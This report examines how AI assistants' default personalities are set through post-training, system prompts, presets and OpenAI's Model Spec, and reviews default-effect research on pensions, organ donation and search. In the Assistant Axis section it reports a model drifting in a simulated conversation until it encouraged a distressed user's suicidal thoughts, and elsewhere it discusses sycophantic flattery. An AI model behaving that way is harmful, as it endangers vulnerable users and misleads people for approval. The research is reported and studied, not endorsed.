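# Choosing a default personality for AI assistants when most users never change the settings

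## What a default personality is and how it is set

The default personality of an AI assistant is the manner it adopts when neither the user nor an app developer has asked for a different one. It includes how friendly, formal and blunt the replies are, and how readily the assistant gives praise. Every company that offers an assistant has to choose one, as OpenAI has for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude, Google for Gemini and Microsoft for Copilot. Users can change it, though few seem to.

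OpenAI publishes sample replies that show how ChatGPT's personality settings differ. In one sample, a user says that somebody read their message an hour ago and asks whether they are overthinking it. On the Efficient setting, ChatGPT answers "You are assuming intent from silence" and adds that an hour without a reply is not unusual. On the Friendly setting, it answers "Probably", reassures the user that this is "not a moral failing, it's just how the brain fills in blanks", and suggests putting the matter aside. The replies reach much the same verdict, but the Efficient one corrects a mistake in reasoning, while the Friendly one also tries to make the user feel better. Some people would find the Efficient reply cold, and others would find the Friendly one cloying.

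Personality here means only this observable manner. OpenAI's first published document on how its models should behave listed tone, personality and response length as parts of "model behavior" (OpenAI, 2024), and a reader can judge all three from the text alone. Choosing a default does not require settling whether anything inside the model feels sympathy.

Warmth is how much friendliness, empathy and encouragement the replies express. It is distinct from sycophancy, which is agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. The Friendly reply above is warm but not sycophantic, because it tells the user that they probably are overthinking. A curt "looks fine" about a bad business plan would be sycophantic even though it lacks warmth.

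### The layers of control

Seven layers shape the manner that a given user meets. The company acts first, and the user's own requests come last.

| Layer | Who controls it | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | The company that makes the model | Everyone who uses that model |
| System prompt | The company in its own app, developers in theirs | Every chat in that app |
| Preset | The user, from a menu the company writes | All of that user's chats |
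| Sliders | The user, within a range the company fixes | All of that user's chats |
| Custom instructions | The user, in their own words | All of that user's chats |
| Memory | The user and the company's model together | That user's later chats |
| Request in the chat | The user | Usually that conversation |

A language model is first trained to predict text, and at that stage it can continue a pirate's speech as readily as a lawyer's letter. It learns to behave as an assistant in a later stage called post-training, when developers train it on curated conversations, reward the kinds of reply that human raters preferred, and sometimes train it against a written specification. The resulting personality is stored in the model's parameters, which ChatGPT users cannot inspect or edit. OpenAI can change it for everyone by updating the model, as it did on 10 February 2026 with GPT-5.2 Instant, when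 it told users to expect replies "more measured and grounded in tone". Three days later it removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT, so people who liked how those models wrote could no longer use them in ChatGPT.

The system prompt is text that the model maker or a developer places before the conversation to direct the model. Users normally do not see it. A bank that builds a service bot on another company's model can use the system prompt to require formal replies, so its customers get the manner the bank chose instead of the one the model maker chose.

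Presets are ready-made personalities that users pick from a menu. ChatGPT has six besides Default: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. A change applies immediately to all of the user's chats, including old ones. According to OpenAI, a preset does not change what ChatGPT can do or its safety rules, and it does not affect everything ChatGPT writes for the user. For example, a user who has selected Friendly and asks for code to calculate shipping costs gets ordinary code. In December 2025, OpenAI added the sliders shown in the table, which let users turn individual traits such as warmth and enthusiasm up or down.

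Custom instructions are directions that a user writes once and the assistant applies to every chat. They let the user ask for things that no menu offers, such as "never open with a compliment", but the user has to know what to ask for.

Memory, the store of facts and preferences that an assistant carries over from earlier chats, is the one layer that can change without a deliberate act by anyone. The user can dictate entries, but the model can also infer them from past conversations. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the rules that OpenAI published for memory in October 2026. The model should not treat a one-off request, such as one for a harsh critique of a cover letter, as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. It should also distinguish what the user said from what it inferred.

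The layers can conflict. OpenAI warns that a saved memory asking for serious, professional replies may weaken the preset, and an instruction in the conversation may do the same. A user who selects Quirky may therefore notice little change in the replies.

Other assistants combine similar controls differently. In November 2024, Anthropic gave Claude a menu of styles that included Formal, Concise and Explanatory, and also let users create a style from samples of their own writing. Google has relied more on written instructions. Gemini users can save standing instructions or build "Gems", separate versions of the assistant with their own instructions. In October 2025, Microsoft gave Copilot an optional mode, Real Talk, that challenges the user's assumptions more readily. Users of all four assistants can also ask for a different style in the chat.

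### Which instruction wins

With so many layers, a model needs a rule for resolving conflicts between them. OpenAI's rule is in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the newest version, dated 29 October 2026. The Spec describes a goal that OpenAI concedes its models do not yet fully meet.

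The Spec gives every instruction a level of authority. OpenAI (2025) set out five levels in the version of October 2025, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, who compared the old text with the new, found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. From the top down, the levels are:

1. **Root.** Rules that only the Spec itself can contain and that nobody can override in a conversation, such as those against contributing to catastrophic harm.
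2. **System.** Rules that OpenAI can vary between products or groups of users, for instance by age, and that developers and users cannot override.
3. **Developer.** Instructions from whoever builds an app on the model, plus some defaults that developers can change.
4. **User.** Requests from the person in the chat, plus defaults in the Spec that give way only to an explicit instruction.
5. **Guideline.** Defaults in the Spec that give way to context alone.

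To apply the ranking, the model collects every instruction that might apply to its reply. It then drops any that conflict with a higher-level instruction or that a later message at the same level has replaced, and follows the rest.

For personality, the difference between the bottom two levels matters most. The 2025 version set a professional tone by default, saying the assistant "should sound like a colleague, rather than a close personal friend". Because this was a guideline, a user could change the tone without mentioning it. The model should answer "Hello" with "Hello! How can I assist you today?" and "yooooooooo" with "Yo! What's up?", and the Spec counts the polite reply to "yooooooooo" as a mistake. If the rule had been one level higher, the model would have had to stay professional until the user explicitly asked for a more casual tone.

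OpenAI puts tone at the bottom, along with as many other instructions as it can, to give users as much control as possible and avoid paternalism. It wrote such defaults down because, it argued, leaving them to the model each time is impractical and makes its behaviour harder to predict, even though a model could in theory work out from general principles whether a request for code calls for a long explanation or just the code.

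"Be warm", "Be clear and direct" and "Be suitably professional" were guidelines, the lowest level, but "Be curious" and "Be rationally optimistic" were one level up, among the defaults that only an explicit instruction can remove. OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance in the October 2026 revision and now wants style to adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

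Mowshowitz objects that some of the removed material was never about style. The old Spec had whole sections on loving humanity and on curiosity, and he thinks a company that treats these as style has misunderstood them. His objection is stronger for love of humanity than for curiosity, because the old Spec's example of curiosity was about tone. It gave three explanations of how two apps agree on a secret key. All three conveyed the same basic idea, and OpenAI rejected one for being dry and another for gushing.

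Objectivity is one default affecting personality that ranks above the guidelines. The model should approach questions objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks it to argue from a particular perspective, and it should not infer such a request from what they seem to want to hear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, connects this with the growing criticism of chatbots that flatter. If context alone could override this default, stating a strong opinion would in effect be a request for agreement. Under the Spec, the model may adjust the wording of its verdict on a business plan in response to a user's slang, but it should not change the verdict because the user is clearly proud of the plan.

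The Spec also says that preferences the model infers from context never outrank explicit instructions at the same level or above, as Cornelißen notes. If a developer asks for brevity, the model should keep its answers short, even if it has concluded from earlier chats that the user enjoys long ones.

OpenAI can also set defaults for whole groups. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (18 August 2026), the company announced that it automatically moves people to a separate version of ChatGPT if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. That version differs mainly in its safety protections and support for learning, but OpenAI could set a default personality for a group in the same way.

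### The default persona inside the model

The Spec describes the assistant OpenAI intends, while research on models' internal workings gives some idea of what post-training produces. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for the default persona in three models whose parameters anyone can download: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The paper uses "persona" to mean the whole character a model plays, not only its manner.

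The researchers drew up 275 roles, from *editor* and *jester* to *ghost*, and wrote five system prompts for each. The model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. As it answered, they recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They discarded replies that did not fit the role, then averaged the activations for each role into a single point. They also recorded activations while the model answered the questions as itself. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the directions along which the points differed most.

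The main direction was nearly the same in all three models. Fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts were towards one end, and reviewers, evaluators and consultants were towards the other. The default assistant was almost at the very end of the reviewers' side, 0.03 away on a scale where the two most extreme roles mark 0 and 1. On the other leading directions, it was at least 0.27 from either end. To get a direction they could manipulate, the researchers subtracted the average of the role-playing points from the default point and named the result the Assistant Axis. When they pushed a model's activations away from the assistant end, the model became more willing to claim another identity, and a harder push often made it speak in a mystical, theatrical way.

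The default personality also differed between models. The traits closest to the default included *calm* and *methodical* for Gemma, *pensive* and *educational* for Qwen, and *patient* and *diplomatic* for Llama.

The researchers write that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default. The models stayed close to it when answering coding and how-to questions, but drifted in conversations with users who were emotionally vulnerable or who pressed them to reflect on their own processes. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. The researchers reduced the harm by holding its activations within the normal range. The default a company chooses may therefore be least reliable in the conversations where the model's manner matters most.

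The axis separates acting as an assistant from playing someone else, so it is not a control for warmth. Lu and colleagues did not test the much larger models behind today's commercial assistants. Across ordinary chat replies, the persona directions accounted for 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations. The researchers think the rest probably reflects the replies' content and syntax.

### Why every assistant has a default

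A company that tries to ship an assistant with no personality may still give it one. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's Default setting as "clear and neutral", but in OpenAI's samples, Default tells the user with the unanswered message that it is "totally normal to start spiraling a bit" and greets a request for a space-themed game with "Nice" and a rocket emoji.

Removing these touches would only give the assistant a different manner. In an example from the 2025 Spec, a user says they feel a bit sad and asks how the assistant is doing. One possible reply is that the assistant is a language model without feelings but can answer questions. OpenAI marked that reply as a violation, "Not natural or empathetic". Its wording is neutral, but a sad person would probably take it as a rebuff.

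Some languages require an assistant to choose a level of formality. In German, it has to address its user as *du* (informal) or *Sie* (formal), and it can avoid the pronoun for only a sentence or two before it sounds odd. A company that let users pick a manner before the first reply would still have to choose a manner for asking them.

The same holds for OpenAI's decision to retire its style guidance. An earlier OpenAI announcement described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful", a description outsiders could check replies against. If the rule is that style should follow people's preferences, the model has little to go on when a new user has stated none and typed only a few words. That user gets whatever style post-training and the system prompt produce until they say or show that they want something else.

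## Why people keep the option they are given

People often keep the option that applies if they do nothing, even when they could easily ask for another. Economists call the resulting increase in that option's uptake the default effect. The best-known evidence comes from pensions and organ donation, where the stakes are far higher than with a chatbot's tone and the records are much better.

In *The Power of Suggestion* (2000), Madrian and Shea studied a large American health care and insurance company that changed how its staff joined the 401(k) plan, a pension scheme in which employees save part of their pay. Until April 1998, anyone who wanted to join had to fill in a form or phone, then choose a savings rate and funds. From that month, the company enrolled new recruits automatically and put 3 per cent of their pay into a money market fund, a cautious choice for long-term savings. Recruits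 could leave the plan, or change the rate or the fund, at any time. The funds on offer, the permitted rates and the employer's top-up stayed the same.

Among employees with three to fifteen months at the company, participation rose from 37 to 86 per cent. Of those the company had enrolled automatically, 76 per cent were saving exactly 3 per cent of their pay, the default rate, compared with about 10 per cent of participants hired earlier. Of all the new recruits, 61 per cent had both the default rate and the default fund, a combination that only about 1 per cent of earlier staff had chosen for themselves.

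The default also led some people to save less. Madrian and Shea estimated that 53 per cent of recruits would be saving at the default rate of 3 per cent if automatic enrolment had only drawn in people who would otherwise have saved nothing. The actual figure was 65 per cent. The extra 12 per cent would apparently have joined anyway and picked a different rate, probably a higher one, since three-quarters of participants who chose for themselves saved at least 6 per cent. Low earners were the most likely to keep the default. Among those earning less than $20,000 a year, 74 per cent kept it, compared with 30 per cent of those earning in the $70,000s.

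The study compared people hired in different years, so it was not a randomised experiment. But the groups were similar, and Madrian and Shea checked the one other thing that had changed, the end of a one-year wait before new staff could join the plan, which seemed to make almost no difference. Little besides the default could plausibly explain a 49-point change in participation in a year.

In a well-known 2003 study, the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared European countries where people must register to become organ donors with those where people are donors unless they object. Where people had to register, the share who counted as consenting ranged from 4 per cent in Denmark to 28 per cent in the Netherlands. Where they had to object, the lowest share was 86 per cent, in Sweden, and most were above 99 per cent. The Dutch government had sent more than 12 million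 letters asking people to register, in a country of under 16 million, but the consent rate did not change.

Countries differ in many ways, so Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment that asked 161 people to imagine they had just moved to a new state. When the state's default was not to be a donor, 42 per cent agreed to donate, compared with 82 per cent when the default was to be one. When there was no default and people had to choose, 79 per cent agreed. The donor default therefore gave nearly the same result as asking people outright, while the non-donor default gave a much lower rate. People can be equally likely to keep two defaults even when one is much closer to what they would have chosen themselves.

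Where organ donation is the default, a consent rate of 99 per cent includes people who never made a choice, because silence counts as consent. Actual donations differed much less than consent rates between countries with and without this default. After allowing for religion, education and medical infrastructure, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that a donation default raised donations from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, about 16 per cent. Families can still object, and hospitals need staff and equipment to carry out transplants. The review *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019) concluded that presumed consent is one factor among many and urged investment in the health services that recover and transplant organs. Similarly, if an assistant's maker reports that nearly everyone keeps the default personality, that figure would include both users who like it and users who have never thought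 about it.

### Effort and delay

Researchers usually give three reasons why people keep a default: switching takes effort, the default looks like a recommendation, and people judge the other options against it. Most real defaults combine all three, so separating their effects requires an experiment designed for that purpose.

*Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) describes an experiment with 949 employees of Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator, which was launching a savings account linked to salaries. An open lottery set each employee's default contribution at either 0 or 5 per cent of pay, and determined whether the company would add nothing, 25 per cent or 50 per cent to whatever the employee saved. Two months later, employees who had started at 5 per cent were 40 percentage points more likely to be saving than those who had started at 0. The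 5 per cent default increased participation about as much as the 50 per cent top-up did.

Everyone knew that a lottery had set the starting rate, so nobody had reason to take it as the employer's recommendation. Of the 472 employees who could have chosen to move to 5 per cent, only 6 did, and most people who opted in chose the maximum of 10 per cent. Switching was not physically hard either, since employees could tell the human resources department in person, by phone, by email or by text message, and surveys found that most knew this.

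Having to work out what they wanted seemed to hold employees back. The researchers tried several ways of getting them to switch. Fewer than 3 per cent switched after receiving a text message with their current rate and the number to call. In another group, which was offered a phone consultation about their savings, 11.5 per cent switched. Of the 54 people in that group who switched, 47 had asked the adviser to calculate what they would end up with at different rates. Employees chose whether to ask for these calculations, so this is not proof that the calculations led them to switch, but people who took up other parts of the call were not clearly more likely to switch.

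Even a small effort can keep people on a default for a long time, because they put off switching. The researchers borrowed a model of this from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. Suppose that switching takes effort *c* and brings a later benefit *v*, and that a person multiplies everything in the future by *β*, which is below 1 for someone who favours the present. Switching today is then worth *βv* − *c*. Switching tomorrow, seen from today, is worth *βv* − *βc*, because tomorrow's effort is discounted too. Waiting therefore appears to save (1 − *β*)*c*, which is 30 per cent of the effort when *β* is 0.7. Unless the loss from another day with the default is greater than this, the person waits, intending to switch tomorrow. The next day the calculation is the same, so they wait again.

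The employees behaved roughly as the model predicts. Blumenstock and colleagues measured each person's *β* by offering choices between earlier and later payments, and those who favoured the present more were more likely to stay at the default. Employees at the ninetieth percentile of *β* were 9 percentage points less likely to stay than those at the tenth. That difference is modest compared with the default effect of 40 points, so procrastination probably explains only part of the effect.

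The model fits an assistant's personality well. A user who finds the assistant's praise slightly irritating loses very little by putting up with it for one more day. To get rid of it, they would have to find the setting, guess what "Candid" or "Efficient" will mean in practice, and perhaps write an instruction. People can put off dealing with such a mild annoyance for years.

### The default as advice

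People who don't know what to choose may reasonably assume that whoever set the default did know. In *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) used four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving to test whether policymakers' views affect the defaults they set and whether other people infer those views from the defaults. When participants were asked to choose a default as if they were policymakers, those who favoured donation tended to make it the default. Other participants, told only what the default was, inferred that policymakers who had made donation the default believed people ought to donate.

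The American pension study also offers evidence that people treat a default as advice. The company automatically enrolled only new recruits, and put their money into a money market fund by default. Employees hired earlier still had to join the plan and choose their own funds, so inertia could not explain which fund they chose. Yet those in this group who joined the plan after the change were much more likely to put all their money into the money market fund than those who had joined before it. Madrian and Shea's explanation is that they had seen where the company put the new recruits' money and took it as a recommendation.

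People treat a default as advice only if they trust whoever set it. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which defaults had less effect when people distrusted whoever had set them. Many users probably assume that an AI company has tested its assistant's manner and chosen the one that suits most people. Others may suspect that the company made it friendly to keep them talking. These users have less reason to defer to the default, though distrust alone won't get them to open the settings menu.

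### The default as the reference point

The remaining explanation is that a default changes how people see the options. Once they think of the default as theirs, they see switching as giving up some things to gain others, and people generally weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size.

Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, tested the effect of defaults using light bulbs. Participants imagined that a contractor had renovated their home and fitted 18 bulbs, either incandescent bulbs costing $9 in total or energy-saving fluorescent bulbs costing $54 in total. The contractor offered to swap them the next day with no charge for labour. When the incandescent bulbs were already fitted, 43.8 per cent of participants chose them, compared with only 20.2 per cent when the fluorescent bulbs were fitted.

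Before choosing, participants typed their thoughts one at a time and marked which bulb each thought favoured. They tended to think of the installed bulb's good points first and to list more of them. The researchers suggest that remembering reasons for one bulb makes it harder to remember reasons for the other, so whichever side comes first ends up with the longer list. The lists also predicted the choices. In the first experiment, 9 per cent of people whose early thoughts favoured the fluorescent bulb chose the incandescent one, compared with 60 per cent of the rest.

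That correlation does not show that thinking well of a bulb leads people to choose it, because the preference could come first. So in another experiment, Dinner and colleagues controlled which bulb participants considered first. One group began by listing reasons to choose the installed bulb, as they would probably have done anyway, and the default shifted their choices by 39 percentage points. The other group began with reasons to choose the bulb that was not installed, and the default's effect fell to 7 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The bulbs, the prices and the effort of switching were the same in both groups.

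That is good evidence that the reference point can produce a default effect, but weaker evidence that advice and effort had no effect. The researchers tested for advice by asking people whether they had chosen a bulb because the contractor seemed to want them to, but few people are good at noticing or admitting that sort of influence. The last experiment also had only 126 participants, all making an imaginary purchase.

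For AI assistants, this would mean that two users with identical tastes could disagree about whether a warm or a blunt assistant is better, depending on which one they already use. Someone considering a switch from warm to blunt would think first of the encouragement they would lose, while someone considering the opposite switch may think first of the padding they would have to read.

What a company should do depends on why people keep the default. Dinner and colleagues suggest that if effort keeps people where they are, the remedy is to make switching easier and set the default to what people would choose without one. If people take the default as advice, whoever sets it should either be willing to recommend it or say that it isn't a recommendation. If the default shapes people's preferences, asking them what they prefer won't settle which default to set, and someone has to judge which option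 will serve them better in use. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, show that uncertainty about the cause can favour either a default that as few people as possible have to leave or one that pushes people to choose for themselves.

### How large the effect is

A meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues is a better guide to the typical effect of defaults than famous examples are. It combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, from studies that compared opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. In studies with a yes-or-no outcome, that came to about 27 percentage points.

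The results varied widely. Of the 58, 46 were clearly positive, ten were not clearly different from zero, and in two the default made people less likely to choose the option. The researchers attributed 98 per cent of this variation to real differences between studies rather than sampling error. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and worse for environmental choices, possibly because people hold firmer views about the environment. They also worked better when the design made the default look like advice or like the existing state of affairs. How easy it was to switch made no measurable difference, but few of the studies varied it much. Governments vary it a great deal. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, but later required a notarised statement.

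An assistant's personality belongs with the consumer products, which suggests that its default has a strong effect. But the 27-point average is the difference between two opposite defaults, and Jachimowicz and colleagues left out comparisons with a forced choice. In the organ donation experiment, consent rates under the two defaults differed by 40 points, but one of them was only 3 points from the rate with no default. The average can suggest how differently users might behave under a warm default and a cool one, but it can't be used to tell which is closer to what they want.

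People may be less likely to keep a default when they have time to think. White et al. (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, object that prominent researchers have described default effects almost as a law of nature, despite many studies with null or negative results. In their four experiments, the default had a bigger advantage when people had to decide quickly, and a trivial advantage or none when they had more time. This finding is less reassuring for AI assistants, because the participants knew they were making a decision, whereas a new ChatGPT user can ask a question and get an answer without ever learning that there was a tone to choose.

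Published studies may overstate the effect of defaults, because journals prefer striking results and experiments in which a default did nothing may never have appeared. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this bias and found, if anything, the reverse. Their correction added eight studies estimated to be missing, which raised the average effect from 0.68 to 0.80. They advised caution, because such tests can mislead when studies differ as much as these do.

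In 2022, researchers publicly disputed how well nudges work in general. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without banning anything or altering prices much, and defaults are one kind. Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies in *The Effectiveness of Nudging* and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, with the strongest results for techniques that restructure the decision, such as defaults. In their reply, *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*, Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that allows for unpublished failures and found an average effect of 0.04, close to zero.

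The correction reduced the estimated effects of some nudges much more than others. It left little evidence that giving people information or reminders works, and it was inconclusive about the group of nudges that includes defaults. This is a reason to distrust the 27-point average as a forecast, but there is still little reason to doubt that defaults can be powerful, because the best evidence for that doesn't come from averaging small experiments. The Afghan study randomised employees within one firm, tracked their contributions in company records, and found a 40-point effect.

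The effect of a default can also fade over time. Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, estimated that automatic enrolment in nine American 401(k) plans raises the amount saved over the long run by only 0.6 per cent of income. Many employees cash out their pension when they change jobs, and people who weren't enrolled automatically tend to join later of their own accord.

Early research on pension defaults suggested that their effect weakens over time. In the company that Madrian and Shea studied, participation among staff who had to sign up for themselves rose with each year of service. Among automatically enrolled savers, the share with the default contribution rate and fund fell from 92 per cent at first to 57 per cent after fifteen months. A survey of assistant users in their first month could similarly overstate a default's lasting effect. However, a pension default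 affects savings that build up over decades, and savers can undo it by withdrawing the money. An assistant's tone affects users as they read its replies, so a user who switches after a year has still had a year of the default.

### Search engines and the limits of asking

Decisions about pensions and organ donation are rare and important. A search engine is more like an AI assistant because people use it daily, pay nothing for it, and can change it in a minute. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 American desktop users and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. Nearly all of these users did most of their searching on Google, and the researchers tested several ways to reduce their reliance on it.

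Researchers asked one group which search engine they wanted as their default and walked them through setting it. This removed the effort of switching and made the choice impossible to overlook. Among the Google users, 1.2 per cent switched to Bing. Taken alone, this result suggests that Google users have the search engine they want.

The researchers offered most of a second group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose freely. Of the Google users offered $10, 58 per cent took the money and switched. After the two weeks, when staying on Bing no longer paid anything, 33 per cent of the switchers kept it. People willing to switch for $10 probably cared less about Google to begin with, so a fair comparison includes those who refused. Even if none of the refusers would have changed, about 19 per cent of everyone offered the money chose Bing, compared with 1.2 per cent of those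 whom the researchers only asked.

The difference between the two groups was experience. Two-thirds of those who stayed with Bing said it was better than they had expected, and 57 per cent said they had got used to it, which suggests that habit can form around a new product in a fortnight. Bing users who tried Google learned much less, presumably because they already knew Google.

In a third group, the researchers offered Google users $10 to make Bing their default for two days, then left them alone. Four in five accepted. They were free to switch back on the third day, but 66 per cent were still using Bing after a week and 46 per cent after two months. When the researchers asked those who had stayed why, 38 per cent said that they preferred Bing and 42 per cent said that they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered, a difference that search logs alone would not have shown.

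Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate how much each obstacle mattered. Switching itself was a negligible obstacle, but 34 per cent of users were persistently inattentive, meaning that they would stay with a default even if they strongly preferred the alternative. This report calls them passive users, and an easier settings menu would not help them. The researchers also calculated that making Bing the default in every browser would raise its market share by 39 percentage points. The average user would be worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people who much prefer Google would never switch back.

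The participants were better educated and better off than Americans in general, and people who take online surveys for money may find a browser setting less daunting than most. If so, the share of inattentive users in the wider population could be higher. The problem is probably worse for assistants than for search engines, because nearly every Bing user has heard of Google, while many chatbot users may not know that the chatbot could talk to them differently. If asked which manner they prefer, these users would be judging something they had never tried, as Google users did when asked about Bing.

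In a further test, the extension reversed the order of the search results for some of the people the study had paid to use Bing, so that the least relevant results on the page came first. These users noticed and rated Bing's quality lower, but the researchers detected no significant drop in how many kept using it. They estimated a fall of 3.4 percentage points, though the data were consistent with anything from no fall to one of 9 points. A company that tracked only whether people stayed could therefore make its product noticeably worse without realizing it.

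## Whether assistant users keep the default, and whether they can leave it

In the search engine experiment, a browser extension recorded every search, so the researchers knew exactly who had switched. Outsiders have no comparable data for AI assistants. No company appears to have published the share of users who have changed its assistant's personality, whether through a preset, a written instruction or a request in the chat. The public evidence consists of a few figures that companies released while explaining something else and a few small academic samples.

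### The published figures

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), an account of an odd verbal habit in its models, gives the only usage figure for a preset: Nerdy, which OpenAI withdrew in March 2026, had produced 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses.

The share of users who had chosen Nerdy could be higher or lower than 2.5 per cent. It would be 1.25 per cent if they sent twice as many messages as the average user, and 5 per cent if they sent half as many. People who explore the settings are probably heavier users than most, so the lower figure is more likely. Nerdy was also one of seven presets besides Default, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it was a popular one. The figure leaves out everyone who moved a slider, wrote custom instructions or asked for a different tone. It is consistent with 5 per cent of users having changed something, or with 40 per cent.

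Even less is documented about how many people write custom instructions. Every ChatGPT plan includes them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. *Offscript* (2025), which presents a tool for checking whether models obey custom instructions, notes that researchers have paid little attention to how people use them. Its test material came from instructions that people had shared on Reddit, and those people are unlikely to be typical.

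Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, came closer to counting the users who have custom instructions. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to study how personalisation changes a model's answers, and asked them in a survey to paste in any custom instructions they had. But just before that question, they invited anyone who had none but wanted some to write them on the spot. The paper doesn't report what share of users had custom instructions, and a share calculated from these answers would be too high.

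Memory offers a rough substitute, because asking an assistant to remember something is a kind of standing request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that 4.64 per cent followed a direct command from the user. ChatGPT made the rest without one. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that 25 of 80 regular ChatGPT users who donated their chat histories had asked it to remember something at least once. Those requests could concern anything, so presumably far fewer than 25 users had asked for a preferred manner. Still, a fair minority of regular users seem to give an assistant lasting directions occasionally.

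Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) surveyed 109 people for *Who Controls the Conversation?* and found that they wanted meaningful control over system prompts, though what counted as meaningful depended on which part of the assistant's behaviour was at issue. But expressing a wish in a survey takes little effort, and the Google users in the last section showed that stated preferences can be a poor guide to what people will do.

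### Defaults for models

Better figures exist for a related choice, which model to use. Before August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering, had to select it themselves. GPT-5 then became the default for all logged-in users. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe it as a single system that switches automatically between faster and more deliberate answers.

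On 10 August, a few days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the share of people using a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent among free users, and from 7 to 24 per cent among Plus subscribers. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted the numbers as evidence of how few people had used the old menu to get a better model.

That reading is mostly right. Plus subscribers were paying for access to these models, yet on a typical day 93 per cent of them didn't use one. Some didn't need to, since many questions don't require long reasoning, and a daily figure misses people who used a reasoning model once a week. The later figures also combine people the system switched automatically with people who chose the reasoning version themselves, perhaps out of curiosity about a new product. But tastes don't change enough in a few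 days to triple a figure like this, so most of the rise probably came from the new default.

OpenAI later reversed part of the change. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that in December 2025 the company stopped switching models automatically for free users and for subscribers to Go, a cheaper paid plan. Those users now got the fast model unless they chose another. By then, many had four months' experience with reasoning models, rather like the Google users who had been paid to try Bing. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many went on to select reasoning by hand, which could show whether trying an alternative makes people more willing to leave a default.

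GPT-4o is the closest case to users choosing a personality. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then restored it after complaints from subscribers, some of whom preferred its warmth and conversational style. OpenAI (2026) reported that by January 2026 only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and gave this as one reason for retiring it.

The figure understates the model's appeal, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying users (Willison, 2025). If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who could choose it. Some of its admirers may also have moved to a newer model and selected the Friendly preset. Even 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users is more than 800,000 people. Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, put the total at more than 800 million in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, her November 2025 post on the launch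 of GPT-5.1.

### Changing the tone in one sentence

Pensions may be a poor guide to assistants, because a user can change an assistant's tone with a single sentence. An employee who dislikes the default savings rate has to find out whom to contact, while a user who dislikes a gushing reply can type "less enthusiasm, please" into the chat without knowing that the settings menu exists. Some users don't need to ask, because a model that adapts to context will use slang if they do.

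This is a good argument that the effort of switching doesn't cause the default effect, but a weaker argument that the effect doesn't exist. Hardly any of the Afghan employees switched, though they could have done so by text message, and many search engine users were too inattentive to leave a default they disliked. A user who takes the assistant's manner for granted will not think to ask for a different one.

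Unlike a choice made on a pension form, a request in the chat usually applies only to that conversation, so a user who wants blunt replies every day must either keep asking or find a more permanent setting.

Chat logs show that people often correct assistants. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to sort the messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5 per cent of the messages, the user was retrying an earlier request and giving feedback. That feedback could be "shorter", "you missed the second question" or "stop being so cheerful". Jin and colleagues did not count how many of these messages concerned tone, and nobody else appears to have published such a count.

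It should be feasible to count how often users ask an assistant to change its manner. Jin and colleagues used a model to infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users. The model classified 84.5 per cent as wanting serious, formal and professional responses, and 4.9 per cent as wanting casual, friendly and humorous ones. Those labels describe what users seemed to like, not whether they ever asked the assistant to change. A useful count would find each request about the assistant's own manner, leave out requests such as "make this email friendlier", and report what share of users ever make one, how often they have to repeat it and whether the replies change.

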